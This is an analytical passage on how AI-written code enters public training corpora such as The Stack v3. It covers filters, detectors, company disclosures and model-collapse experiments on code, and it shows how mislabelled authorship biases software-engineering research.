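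Near-deduplication might also remove AI-written code because such code is repetitive. Ji and colleagues found that in most of their repositories, more than 70% of the code flagged as AI-written had near-copies when whole files were compared. For single methods, the highest figure was 34%. But their detector seems to flag repetitive code whoever wrote it, so this is weak evidence about AI-written code.

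Most of the reduction in size happens after deduplication, when heuristic filters and size caps on languages such as HTML and JavaScript cut the dataset from 99.3 terabytes to 15.9. The filters drop, for example, files with an average line length above 100 characters or with less than 25% alphabetic characters. Models usually write short lines made of ordinary words, which suggests that their code would pass these tests more often than the average file on GitHub.

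The last step replaces personal data with placeholders, so it would remove Maya's name from a comment that credits her as the author. "Claude" is also a personal name, so it might erase the one word in a notice that identifies the tool.

The dataset card has no field for AI origin and mentions AI-written code only as something that models trained on the data might later produce, under risks such as "over-reliance on generated code". The Hugging Face card for the full corpus lists an `is_generated` field, but its values come from go-enry, a program that identifies programming languages and recognises build output, and the card warns that the field "may be unreliable". *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, states explicitly that a 2025 crawl includes substantial amounts of code that AI wrote or helped to write.

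The Stack v2 had less AI-written code under human names because its snapshot dates from September 2023, after Copilot and ChatGPT were released but before the current agents were. It also included pull requests, which version 3 leaves out. Lozhkov and colleagues removed the pull requests that bots had opened. Today, that rule would remove pull requests from Devin's bot account but keep those that Claude Code opens through a developer's account.

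### Rules against auto-generated files

Filters that remove "auto-generated" files can miss AI-written code. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped any file that go-enry classified as generated, or that contained one of five phrases in its first five lines: "auto-generated", "autogenerated", "automatically generated", "generated automatically" or "this file is generated". Such phrases are typical of code that a build tool writes from a template and can regenerate at any time. The Stack v3 uses nearly the same filters.

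The rule removes some files that declare an AI tool and keeps others, depending on the wording. A file that begins with "auto-generated by ChatGPT" would match one of the rule's phrases, but a file that begins with "AI-generated" or "Generated with Claude Code" would not.

Few files contain a notice crediting an AI tool. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) collected 82,413 files from GitHub that appeared to credit one. Removing 22,736 duplicates and 42,615 text files left about 17,000 code files. A search can miss files, but even a count many times larger would be negligible beside the billions of files in the crawl.

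Some pipelines remove header notices from files but keep the code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a dataset whose builders strip licence and auto-generated headers. If their rule also matches notices that the code is AI-written, that code stays in the dataset without the notice.

### Whether quality scores favour AI-written code

A newer kind of filter asks a language model how good each file is. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, built one for its code models:

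1. DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a general-purpose model, scored 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability.
2. ByteDance trained a much smaller model to predict these scores.
3. The smaller model scored all the GitHub files, and ByteDance dropped roughly the lowest 10%.

The instructions reward "a reasonable amount of comments", function descriptions, consistent formatting and good names. Language models readily write code with all of these features, so the filter could plausibly favour it. The instructions also give a score of zero to auto-generated code with comments like "generated by Django" (a web framework). A scoring model could easily apply this rule to "generated by Claude". The filter would then drop an honestly labelled file but keep the same file without the label.

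Scoring models also respond to things other than quality. When ByteDance applied a similar scorer to web pages, it gave high scores to documentation and shopping sites because of their standardised formatting and low scores to forums with valuable content, so the team had to correct for this. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier learned to treat shorter length as a sign of quality because its good examples happened to be shorter.

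Evidence about code itself is weaker. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared eight models' verdicts on whether functions were correct with test results. On average, the five best judges accepted human-written Java functions 45 percentage points less often than the tests did, while they overrated AI-written ones. Part of this difference arises because the human functions were reference solutions, presumably nearly all correct, so nearly any wrong verdict would lower their rating. Many AI-written functions failed the tests, so wrong verdicts could also raise theirs.

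GPT-4's results allow a fairer comparison. It rejected 28% of the correct Java functions overall, but at least 47% of the human-written ones. That gap may still reflect task difficulty more than style, since the AI-written functions that passed probably solved easier tasks. Models also don't always prefer tidy code more than people do. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that in chat, model judges gave clear explanations more weight than developers did, but in edits they gave clear code less weight.

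The amount of AI style a scorer can reward is also limited, since Horikawa and colleagues tested a code-only detector that did little better than guessing on commits of similar size. A whole new file may be more distinctive than a commit, but a scorer that ignores commit messages still has much less information to use.

A bias towards AI-written code is therefore plausible but unproven, and its effect would depend on how strict the filter is. Suppose AI wrote 5.9% of the files and the filter removes none of them. Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of all files would raise the AI share only to 6.6%, while keeping only the highest-scoring 30% could raise it to almost 20%.

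### Cleaning a million commits with a detector

A team could instead try to remove AI-written code with a detector. The best result in Horikawa and colleagues' full test was a recall of 0.497 and a precision of 0.332, at a base rate of 5.9%. At those rates, a collection of one million commits would contain 59,000 agent commits, and the detector would catch about 29,300 of them. It would also remove about 59,000 commits labeled human, for a total of about 88,000. About 29,700 agent commits would remain among the 912,000 left, so their share would fall only from 5.9% to 3.3%.

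The result is worse for a corpus of files, which has no commit messages, and a stricter threshold achieves very little:

| Detector | Commits removed | Of these, human-labelled | Agents' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, message and code change | 88,000 | 59,000 | 3.3% |
| TF-IDF, code change only | 157,000 | 134,000 | 4.3% |
| XGBoost, highest-scoring 1% | 10,000 | 6,800 | 5.6% |

Even if agents had written a fifth of the 59,000 human-labelled commits without signing them, the best detector would still have been a poor filter, because it would have removed about 47,000 human commits along with about 41,000 AI-written ones.

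Much of the detector's signal comes from long commit messages, so it would tend to remove the human commits in which people explained their changes most fully. The agent commits that remained would tend to have short messages.

In this example, a plain text search would have worked far better than a detector. Horikawa and colleagues identified the 59,000 agent commits by their signatures, so searching for those signatures would remove all 59,000 and no human-labelled commits. A detector is useful only for unsigned commits, and its recall on those is unknown.

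### Signatures, dates and weights

Dropping signed commits is easy and fairly accurate, though occasionally a trailer is false or a person shares a name with an AI tool. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI-assisted security fixes, also had to allow for these errors. The larger problem is that signatures would have identified only a small part of the AI-written code at the time of The Stack v3's crawl, and most of what they identify now comes from Claude Code.

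Removing a commit also doesn't remove its code from a corpus that includes later versions of the files. Chopra traced the bug fixes in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and found that a merged fix was present in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. An AI agent's fix would presumably also remain in later versions, even when their commits name only people.

Dropping every file that an agent has touched would solve this problem but would also discard a lot of older code. In a typical repository, new text makes up only 8.7% of the files a commit changes. If agents' commits are similar, the team would lose more than ten bytes of older code for each byte the agent added. In mature repositories, where the new share is 1.9%, it would lose about fifty. To remove only the agent's lines, the team would need the Git history, which Hugging Face didn't collect.

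A date cutoff doesn't depend on disclosure. Code from before Copilot's preview in June 2021 is almost all human-written. But a model trained only on this code would not learn the languages, libraries and interfaces that appeared in the following five years. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* makes the same point about a 2023 snapshot. The cutoff also discards a lot of human work. If AI wrote 29% of new functions in late 2024, excluding that period would remove about 2.4 human-written functions for each AI-written one.

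Horikawa and colleagues found that human-labelled commits now have longer messages and change more lines per file than before Copilot. Some of that change may be undeclared AI use, but if people's own habits have also changed, an older corpus is a dated record of how they work.

The dates in The Stack v3 are not reliable enough for a cutoff. `repo_created_at` gives the age of the repository rather than the file. `file_timestamp` may also be unreliable, because archives made with Git normally stamp every file with the date of the archived commit. A file from 2015 can therefore appear to date from 2025. An older snapshot such as The Stack v2 is a safer source.

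A gentler option is to keep recent code but give it less weight. Suppose 20% of a corpus is recent, AI wrote 29% of that part, and people wrote everything else. AI-written code is then 5.8% of the total. If the team samples recent code half as often, the AI share of the training data falls to 3.2%. That is about the same reduction as the detector achieved, without deleting any files. The drawback is that new libraries also appear half as often in training.

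Weighting by popularity is less promising. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) required at least 10 stars for crawled repositories, and ByteDance required 100 stars and 100 days of activity for its commit data. These thresholds exclude many brand-new projects, which adopt agents more often. But apart from this age effect, Robbes and colleagues found little difference in adoption between large and small projects, so code from popular projects isn't necessarily written by humans.

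The last option is to keep everything and attach what is known about its origin, such as dates, any signature, and perhaps a detector's score with its error rates. Hugging Face already does something similar for duplicates in its full corpus, keeping them all and numbering the groups so that users can choose their own rule. *SIEVE* (2026), a tool that builds GitHub collections for research, includes a classifier for AI-written code whose scores a team could store in the same way. This approach takes storage and processing, and it doesn't reduce the AI share until somebody uses the added information. It is still the best choice for a corpus that many teams will share, because if one team filters out the wrong code, the others still have it.

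Some evidence suggests that light filtering is enough. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports the best overall benchmark results from keeping files that broke up to six of its quality rules, which preserved more variety. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering seemed to stop mattering with enough computing power. But its data came from before 2023 and probably contained little AI-written text, so the result doesn't show whether AI-written code is harmless.

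### What AI companies disclose

The leading American laboratories publish little about what their training-data filters remove. A California law requires developers to summarise their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It mentions neither code nor the removal of AI-written material. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names specific datasets in its California disclosure. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google's description of Gemini 3 Pro, which is similarly broad and includes "AI-generated synthetic data". That phrase refers to material a company generates on purpose and doesn't cover AI-written code it collects by accident.

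The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, gives OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. The grades cover training data in general, so they don't show whether either company filters AI-written code.

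Microsoft has disclosed more in its technical report on the MAI-Thinking-1 model (Microsoft, 2026), which describes the pre-training data as "human-generated" and says it includes public GitHub code. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which the company explains that it scored web pages with its own AI-content detector, inspected the results by hand and removed domains with a lot of AI-generated material. That passage concerns web pages, not repositories. In *MAI-Thinking-1*, the blogger finisky summarises the policy more broadly, as detecting and removing AI-generated content within the collected sources, and gives June 2025 as the cutoff for GitHub data.

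Claude Code and other agents were already committing to public repositories by June 2025. Unless Microsoft has a code detector far better than any published one, its "human-generated" GitHub data must include some AI-written code. The phrase "human-generated" is accurate only if it means that Microsoft added no synthetic data of its own during pre-training. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* fits that reading, since it reports synthetic data in later training and in the tools that sorted the pre-training data.

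## What happens to models trained on AI-written code

Microsoft presumably removed web domains with a lot of AI-generated material because it expected that material to make its model worse. In experiments, models that train repeatedly on their own output deteriorate badly, but models that train once on code from stronger models often improve. A public code corpus differs from both cases.

### How model collapse works

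Model collapse is the loss of quality and diversity that can occur when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

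Researchers have traced model collapse to three kinds of error. A finite sample leaves out some rare cases by chance. A model may be unable to represent the data's true shape, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also miss the best fit, even with unlimited data. The first is enough to cause collapse on its own.

Suppose that function lengths in a corpus follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 lines and a variance of 25. A very simple model estimates the mean and variance from ten functions and then generates ten new lengths, from which the next model learns. The maximum-likelihood estimate of variance measures each length's distance from the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. With n functions per generation, the estimate is therefore too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k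 generations, the expected variance is:

E[σ²ₖ] = σ²₀ × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With ten functions, the variance of function length falls from 25 to 22.5 after one generation and to 8.7 after ten. The mean also drifts, typically by about four lines over ten generations. In the original corpus, about one function in 740 is longer than 35 lines. With a variance of 8.7 and the mean still at 20, roughly one in five million would be that long.

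Removing the bias in the variance estimate (by dividing by n − 1 instead of n) doesn't prevent collapse. The expected variance then stays at 25, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays at 25 only because a few chains of models reach very large variances while the rest collapse.

Larger samples slow the loss of variance. The expected variance halves in about seven generations with samples of ten functions, but takes 693 generations with samples of 1,000. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also finds that the number of generations needed grows roughly in proportion to sample size.

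Code corpora are so large that sampling error would barely affect their averages, but it can eliminate rare items. If one function in a million uses a certain library call, and a model generates a million functions, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If the next model trains only on those functions, it cannot learn the call.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on real Wikipedia text cut its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34 (lower is better). They then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. With no original text in later generations, the models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The phrase is ambiguous, but on either reading the models remained much better than before fine-tuning. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, the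 loss was minor.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

Most early experiments discarded the old data at every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared that with keeping it. They trained series of small language models on a collection of children's stories, sampling a new collection of the same size after each generation. Error on held-out stories rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, it stayed level or fell for every model size and sampling setting they tried.

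They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. Let d be the number of input variables, T the number of data points per round and σ² the variance of the noise. The expected error after n rounds is:

Replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Adding: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its first-round value if new data replace the old, but only 1.63 times if they accumulate. Accumulating data limits the error because round i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

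More data is not enough by itself. In another run, Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded the old data but made each new synthetic set larger, to match the accumulated total. The models still got worse, though more slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that expanding the synthetic sample fast enough can keep error from exploding, but this takes more and more computing. In the simplest case, estimating a mean, a sample that grows in proportion to the number of training rounds is too small, but one that grows with the square of that number is large enough.

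The bound of 1.645 still allows error up to 64% higher than in the first round. In the image experiments, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. However, the set-up was pessimistic in one respect, because the researchers never added new human data. After ten rounds, nine-tenths of the collection was synthetic.

The language test is also less clean than it looks, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the stories, including those used as the "original" data.

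*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that severe collapse requires strong assumptions and that collapse may be weaker in realistic training.

### Four code models trained on their own output

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran the most direct test on code in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*. They put four open models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters through five rounds each. In every round, the model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps.

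They compared three kinds of review:

- No review. The model trained on whatever it wrote.
- External checks. One rule kept programs that compiled in Python. Another rejected short or repetitive ones.
- Self-review. The model wrote 20,000 programs and kept a quarter of them, either those it found most predictable or those for which it most favoured the word "good" over "bad".

The main test was HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests. The scores after five rounds were:

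| Model | Start | No review | Compile check | Quality rule | Self-review, predictability | Self-review, good/bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Code Llama (7B) | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |

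Every model ended far below its starting score under every rule. Qwen2.5-Coder fell the furthest, from 61 solved problems to 7 without review and 16 with the compile check.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs verification from outside the model, but their final scores don't clearly support that. On HumanEval+, three of the four models scored highest with good/bad self-review, and only Code Llama scored highest with the compile check. On MBPP+, another set of basic Python problems, none of the models scored highest with self-review, and StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored highest with no review.

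The review rules also differed in strictness. By the last round, about 90% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed the compile check, whereas self-review always kept 25%. Self-review might have done better on HumanEval+ only because it kept a smaller share of programs. A fairer test would have kept the same share under both rules.

Differences of a few problems may also be due to chance, because the main comparison uses a single run for each model and rule. With good/bad self-review, SantaCoder solved 10 problems after round four and 17 after round five, so stopping one round earlier would have put it behind the compile check, which had 16. In another test, the researchers reversed some of an external check's decisions at random. The model kept 23% of its original score on HumanEval, the version of the benchmark with fewer tests, when no decisions were reversed, 4% when 5% were reversed, and 26%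 when 20% were reversed. Random mistakes shouldn't improve a useful check, so these differences look like variation between runs.

It is also uncertain whether the models declined because they trained on their own code. With the compile check, between 71% and 95% of the five-round fall on HumanEval+ came in the first round. Intensive fine-tuning on only 5,000 samples can damage a model regardless of who wrote them. None of the regimes used 5,000 human-written programs, a comparison that would have shown how much of the loss came from the fine-tuning itself.

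The researchers also tried replacing 5% of each round's samples with fresh, verified code. The model kept 18% of its initial score, compared with 25% when it trained only on checked synthetic code and 36% with no check. This conflicts with Shumailov and colleagues' finding that 10% original text limited the damage, but the researchers ran each setting only once, so the result is weak evidence that fresh code doesn't help.

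### When review stops filtering

The theory in Song and colleagues' study is more informative than its ranking of the rules. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the model writes program c for task x, and r(x, c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution:

q(c | x) = p(c | x) × r(x, c) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the share of the model's programs for that task that pass review. Suppose 20% of the programs are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 18% of all programs are correct and accepted, and 24% are wrong and accepted, so 18/42, or 43%, of the training set is correct.

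Now suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of both. The correct share remains 20%, because r cancels out of the formula. Self-review stops filtering when, for a given task, the reviewer is equally likely to accept any program the model is likely to write. Song and colleagues prove that training is then identical to training without review. They fear that a model reviewing its own work will reach this point as its output and its review judgments drift together.

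The experiment provides only indirect evidence that this happened. The evidence is that the model's ratings of its own programs rose while its test scores fell. But a rule that always keeps the top-rated quarter is unaffected by a rise that applies equally to all the programs. The rule fails only if correct programs no longer tend to rank above wrong ones.

The same formula shows how verification could prevent collapse. If each new model learned the accepted mix exactly, the first reviewer would raise the correct share from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%. Song and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Ferbach and colleagues, who found that selecting samples with a reward model steers repeated retraining towards that reward.

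A compile check is a much weaker filter because many wrong programs compile. If it passed all the correct programs and 90% of the wrong ones, the share of correct programs would rise only from 20% to 22%. Real models also learn imperfectly from a finite sample, and in the experiment the errors this introduced evidently outweighed any gain from the check.

After ten rounds, 89% of a sample of 500 programs from a run with the compile check passed a "relaxed" execution test, but only 11% ran without any error. The relaxed test also passed programs that stopped because Python couldn't import a library. Some of those may have run fine with the right libraries installed, but the test didn't show whether they worked as intended.

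### Ten generations of Python code

In *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common mistakes in security research with language models, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a longer chain. They fine-tuned the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 50,000 Python samples. The model then continued 128-token openings for up to 2,048 more tokens each, producing a new dataset of 50,000 samples. They trained the next model only on that dataset and repeated the process for ten generations.

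Evertz and colleagues judged each generation's code by its perplexity under the first fine-tuned model. The mean and variance rose over the generations. They plot the distributions but don't give figures for each generation, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

The rise in perplexity means that later code looked less and less like what the first model would write. This failure differs from the shrinking bell curve, in which output settles on the most typical cases and perplexity should fall. Here errors probably accumulated faster than variety disappeared. But unusual code can still be correct, and the researchers didn't test the programs.

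The starting data may not have been written by humans either. The dataset's name, `self-oss-instruct-sc2-exec-filter-50k`, refers to samples that StarCoder2 generated and the dataset's builders filtered by running them. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a small model is repeatedly trained on its own output, starting from filtered AI-written code, and doesn't compare AI-written code with human code.

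### Gains from AI-written code

*AgentPack* provides the best evidence that AI-written code from public repositories can be useful for training. The dataset contains 1.8 million code changes that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor made on GitHub between April and October 2025. Zi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the changes by their signatures and fine-tuned four small models to edit code from a description, using 118,848 of the changes that involved Python.

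For comparison, they used EditCoder, an earlier set based on human commits. HumanEvalFix asks a model to repair a faulty function, and CanItEdit covers a wider range of edits. The scores are the share of attempts that passed the tests:

| Model | HumanEvalFix: base | Human commits | AgentPack | CanItEdit: base | Human commits | AgentPack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
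| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Three of the four models did better when trained on AgentPack than on human commits, by a wide margin on repairs and a narrow one on other edits. Qwen3 gained nothing from either. On JavaScript repairs, where there was no human set for comparison, all four scored 0.01 to 0.06 higher than their base versions.

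These gains don't show that agents write better code than people, because the agents' changes also came with much longer descriptions, a median of 383 characters against 43 and 57 in two earlier collections of commits. A model that learns to edit from instructions should benefit from clearer instructions, even if the code is no better. The older collections also left out changes to more than one file. One way to separate these effects would be to train on human commits with agent-style descriptions.

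Human selection may also have helped. Zi and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that maintainers discard low-quality commits. In the later version, they say only that changes "may have passed through human selection and review". The caution is justified, because the researchers collected Codex's pull requests when they were opened, before anyone had decided whether to merge them.

Companies and researchers also generate training code deliberately, and Song and colleagues mention several examples in their review of earlier work. Phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained partly on material written by GPT-3.5 and solved 50.6% of HumanEval. For Magicoder, researchers had a GPT model write new problems inspired by snippets of real code, and a model with 7 billion parameters reached 70.7%. For SelfCodeAlign, a model wrote its own training examples, and researchers kept those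 that passed when run. These results show that generated code can train a capable model, but they include no comparison here with a model trained on the same amount of human code.

In phi-1, Magicoder and AgentPack, a small model learned once from the output of a stronger one. In the experiments where models collapsed, each model learned from the output of a predecessor with about the same ability, so each round could pass on errors but had no source of new skill.

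### How closely the experiments resemble a real corpus

In Song and colleagues' main experiment, the model being trained had written all of the samples, whereas a real code corpus also contains a great deal of human code. Qwen2.5-Coder's loss of almost nine-tenths of its score is therefore a poor guide to what happens when 5% or even 30% of the code is AI-written.

Whether a corpus accumulates code or replaces it depends on how its builders collect the code. The Stack v3 takes the current version of each file, so if an agent rewrites a file that a person wrote in 2019, the person's version disappears from the next crawl. Unchanged files stay in. A snapshot corpus therefore mostly accumulates, but it loses human code wherever agents rewrite it. A team can avoid that loss by keeping older snapshots or including Git history.

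Public code also comes from many models, whose errors might partly cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, tested this on ordinary text with GPT-2. When all the training data were synthetic, using several source models instead of one improved perplexity by about 2 points, which barely passed a one-sided significance test. When half the data were real, the benefit disappeared. The share of synthetic data mattered much more than the number of models that produced it. Code may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to rely on the variety of AI tools to protect models trained on public code.

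Tests, review and repairs probably help more. A failing test can stop a pull request, a maintainer can reject it, and people often rework an agent's changes. In Song and colleagues' terms, these steps lower r for faulty code. Good tests are also a much stricter check than compiling. But many public repositories have neither tests nor a reviewer, and crawlers collect their code too.

This protection could weaken if an agent writes a change and only a related model reviews it, because the two may miss the same errors. That would bring real repositories closer to the condition in Song and colleagues' theorem, although a failing test would still flag the code, whichever model wrote it.

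The experiments also differ from commercial training in scale. Fine-tuning a finished model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 programs can overwrite skills it learned from billions of lines. A new model trained from scratch on a mixed corpus has no earlier skills to overwrite, and the AI-written part of its data may come from better models. The experiments so far show that a closed loop is dangerous for small models, but the effect of a moderate AI share in a large corpus is still largely unknown.

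### Lost variety and inherited flaws

A model can get better at common tasks while getting worse at rare ones. HumanEval+ would hardly detect this, because it tests short, typical Python functions. If AI tools favour a few popular libraries and people accept those suggestions, the next corpus will contain more code that uses those libraries. A model trained on it would recommend them still more often, even if the AI-written code had no bugs.

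Most of the direct measurements in these experiments are of data other than code. In Wang's text chains, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' face generator lost accessories before it lost major features. Song and colleagues argue mathematically that, for code, each round of retraining stretches some directions of variation more than others, so the most stretched direction comes to dominate. If one direction grows 10% more than the next in each round, the ratio of their variances increases by a factor of 2.6 over five rounds. But they assume this stretching rather than measure it in the generated programs.

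A good filter can narrow the output too. Repeated selection favours whatever the reviewer accepts most readily, so a rule that selects for one tidy way of reading a file would gradually remove other correct ways. A developer who wants code that is both correct and varied would have to measure the two separately, for example by counting libraries and distinct solutions as well as passed tests.

AI-written code can also add variety to training data. In AgentPack, Claude Code changed 14,224 Fortran files and 6,408 OCaml files, and both languages have relatively little public code. Most of those files could come from a few large projects, and the changes may be trivial, but they give a model material it might otherwise lack.

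Models trained on AI-written code may also learn its security flaws. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* ran CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, on 7,703 files that credited an AI tool. CodeQL found 4,241 weaknesses of 77 types, but none in 87.9% of the files. Depending on the AI tool, it found weaknesses in 16% to 19% of Python files and 2.5% to 7% of TypeScript files.

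These files date from February 2024 or earlier, and more than nine in ten were credited to ChatGPT, so the rates may not apply to today's agents. They are evidence only that flawed AI-written code is available to crawlers. Human code has flaws too, so training on AI-written code would do more harm than training on human code only if the AI-written code had more flaws, or flaws that models learned more easily. To test this, a researcher could train two copies of a model, one on flawed files and the other on a matched set of repaired files, and count the weaknesses in the code each one writes.

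### Experiments without a clean control

Unlike Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a team that trains on GitHub doesn't know exactly which of its data came from a model, so it can't set the AI share at 10% or check whether it has passed 30%. It also can't easily tell whether its stock of human code is growing or whether code from agents is gradually replacing it.

The missing label also distorts experiments. Suppose a team has 1,000 files, 59 of them with an AI signature, and AI also wrote 20% of the other 941 without the team knowing. The team trains one model on all the files and another on the 941, and finds no difference between the models. It has compared 24.7% AI-written code with 20%, though it believes it has compared 5.9% with none. A real effect could easily be too small to detect when the two datasets are so similar.

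Training one model only on signed code and the other only on unsigned code would widen the gap between them, but the gap would still be smaller than the full effect. If AI wrote 20% of the unsigned code and the effect grew in proportion to the AI share, the team would measure four-fifths of it. Signed code may also come from different projects and people than unsigned code, so part of the measured gap could have nothing to do with AI.

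Older code is a cleaner control, but a model trained on it would also learn older libraries, so authorship would not be the only difference. Zi and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem, because part of its human data derives from a collection that ends in 2016.

A team could avoid the difference in age by starting with old human functions and having a model rewrite some of them without changing what they do. It could then train otherwise identical models on datasets with 0%, 25% and 50% rewritten code and test them for correctness, variety and security. The team would know for certain which functions the model had written, but those functions would not have gone through the tests, reviews and later repairs that change AI-written code in real projects.

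## Errors in research on how people program

A researcher who studies programmers wants to know what people did in real projects, so she can't have a model rewrite the functions in her sample. Her main evidence is repository history. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Ground Is Shifting*, explain that researchers used to collect measurements by hand, mostly inside companies, until they found that version-control records could supply them. This let them study millions of public projects, but it relied on the assumption, often unstated in papers, that people produced the records.

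### Methods that trust the author field

| Subject | What researchers take from the history | What happens if AI wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Commits or changed lines per developer | An agent's output counts as the developer's effort |
| Skill | How much of a file or library a developer wrote | She looks expert in code she may only have skimmed |
| Style | Naming, layout and wording under each name | Her "style" is partly the model's |
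| Defects | The earlier commit that introduced a bug | The bug counts against her |
| Collaboration | Which developers change the same files | An agent's edits link people who never worked together |

Maya's fix would distort all five. Some research doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the code, such as studies of how a vulnerability spreads from one package to others that depend on it.

Squash merging can break the same methods even when no AI is involved, because it puts several people's work under one author and one date. In eight well-known projects that squash at least some of their pull requests, Bock and colleagues found that 35% to 65% of merged pull requests contained more than one commit. Among public projects with over 1,000 commits, the share that used squash merging rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025.

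### How wrong labels shrink a difference

Many studies compare the average of some measure in AI-labelled and human-labelled code. Let A be the true mean for AI-written code and H the true mean for human-written code. A share m of the "human" group is really AI-written, and a share f of the "AI" group is really human-written. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, mislabelled code has the same mean as other code of its true kind, so:

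Mean of the "AI" group = (1 − f) × A + f × H

Mean of the "human" group = (1 − m) × H + m × A

Observed gap = (1 − m − f) × (A − H)

Suppose AI-written files average 30 comment lines and human-written files average 20. If 30% of the files labeled human are AI-written (m = 0.3) and 10% of the files labeled AI are human-written (f = 0.1), the "AI" group averages 29 and the "human" group 23. The observed gap is 6 lines instead of 10, so the study understates the difference by 40%. An m of 0.3 is realistic for some data, since Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of new US Python functions in late 2024. An f of 0.1 is probably high for most signatures, though VS Code's false Copilot trailers could have produced it for a few weeks.

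With more data, the researcher would only become more confident in the wrong answer of 6. The shrinkage also makes real differences harder to detect. She needs about 2.8 times as many files to find a gap of 6 as reliably as a gap of 10.

*Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) traces part of this result to work from 1973, and warns that even a little misclassification can have major effects on an estimate. Under the formula, an m of 0.05 reduces the gap by only 5%, but the formula holds only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome.

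### Disclosure is not random

Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, studied a method that compares how two groups change over time, where one of them received some treatment. They proved that wrong labels can make a beneficial treatment look harmful, or the reverse. The same algebra applies to a simple comparison of means. Let S be the gap between signed AI code and human code, and U the gap between unsigned AI code and human code:

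Observed gap = (1 − f) × S − m × U

With m = 0.3 and f = 0.1 as before, the observed gap depends heavily on the unsigned code:

| True gap, signed AI code | True gap, unsigned AI code | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | −10 | 12 |
| 10 | 40 | −3 |

In the last row, signed and unsigned AI code both have more comments than human code, yet the study finds that AI code has fewer. That case is extreme, but the study will exaggerate the gap, as in the third row, whenever signed and unsigned AI code differ from human code in opposite directions.

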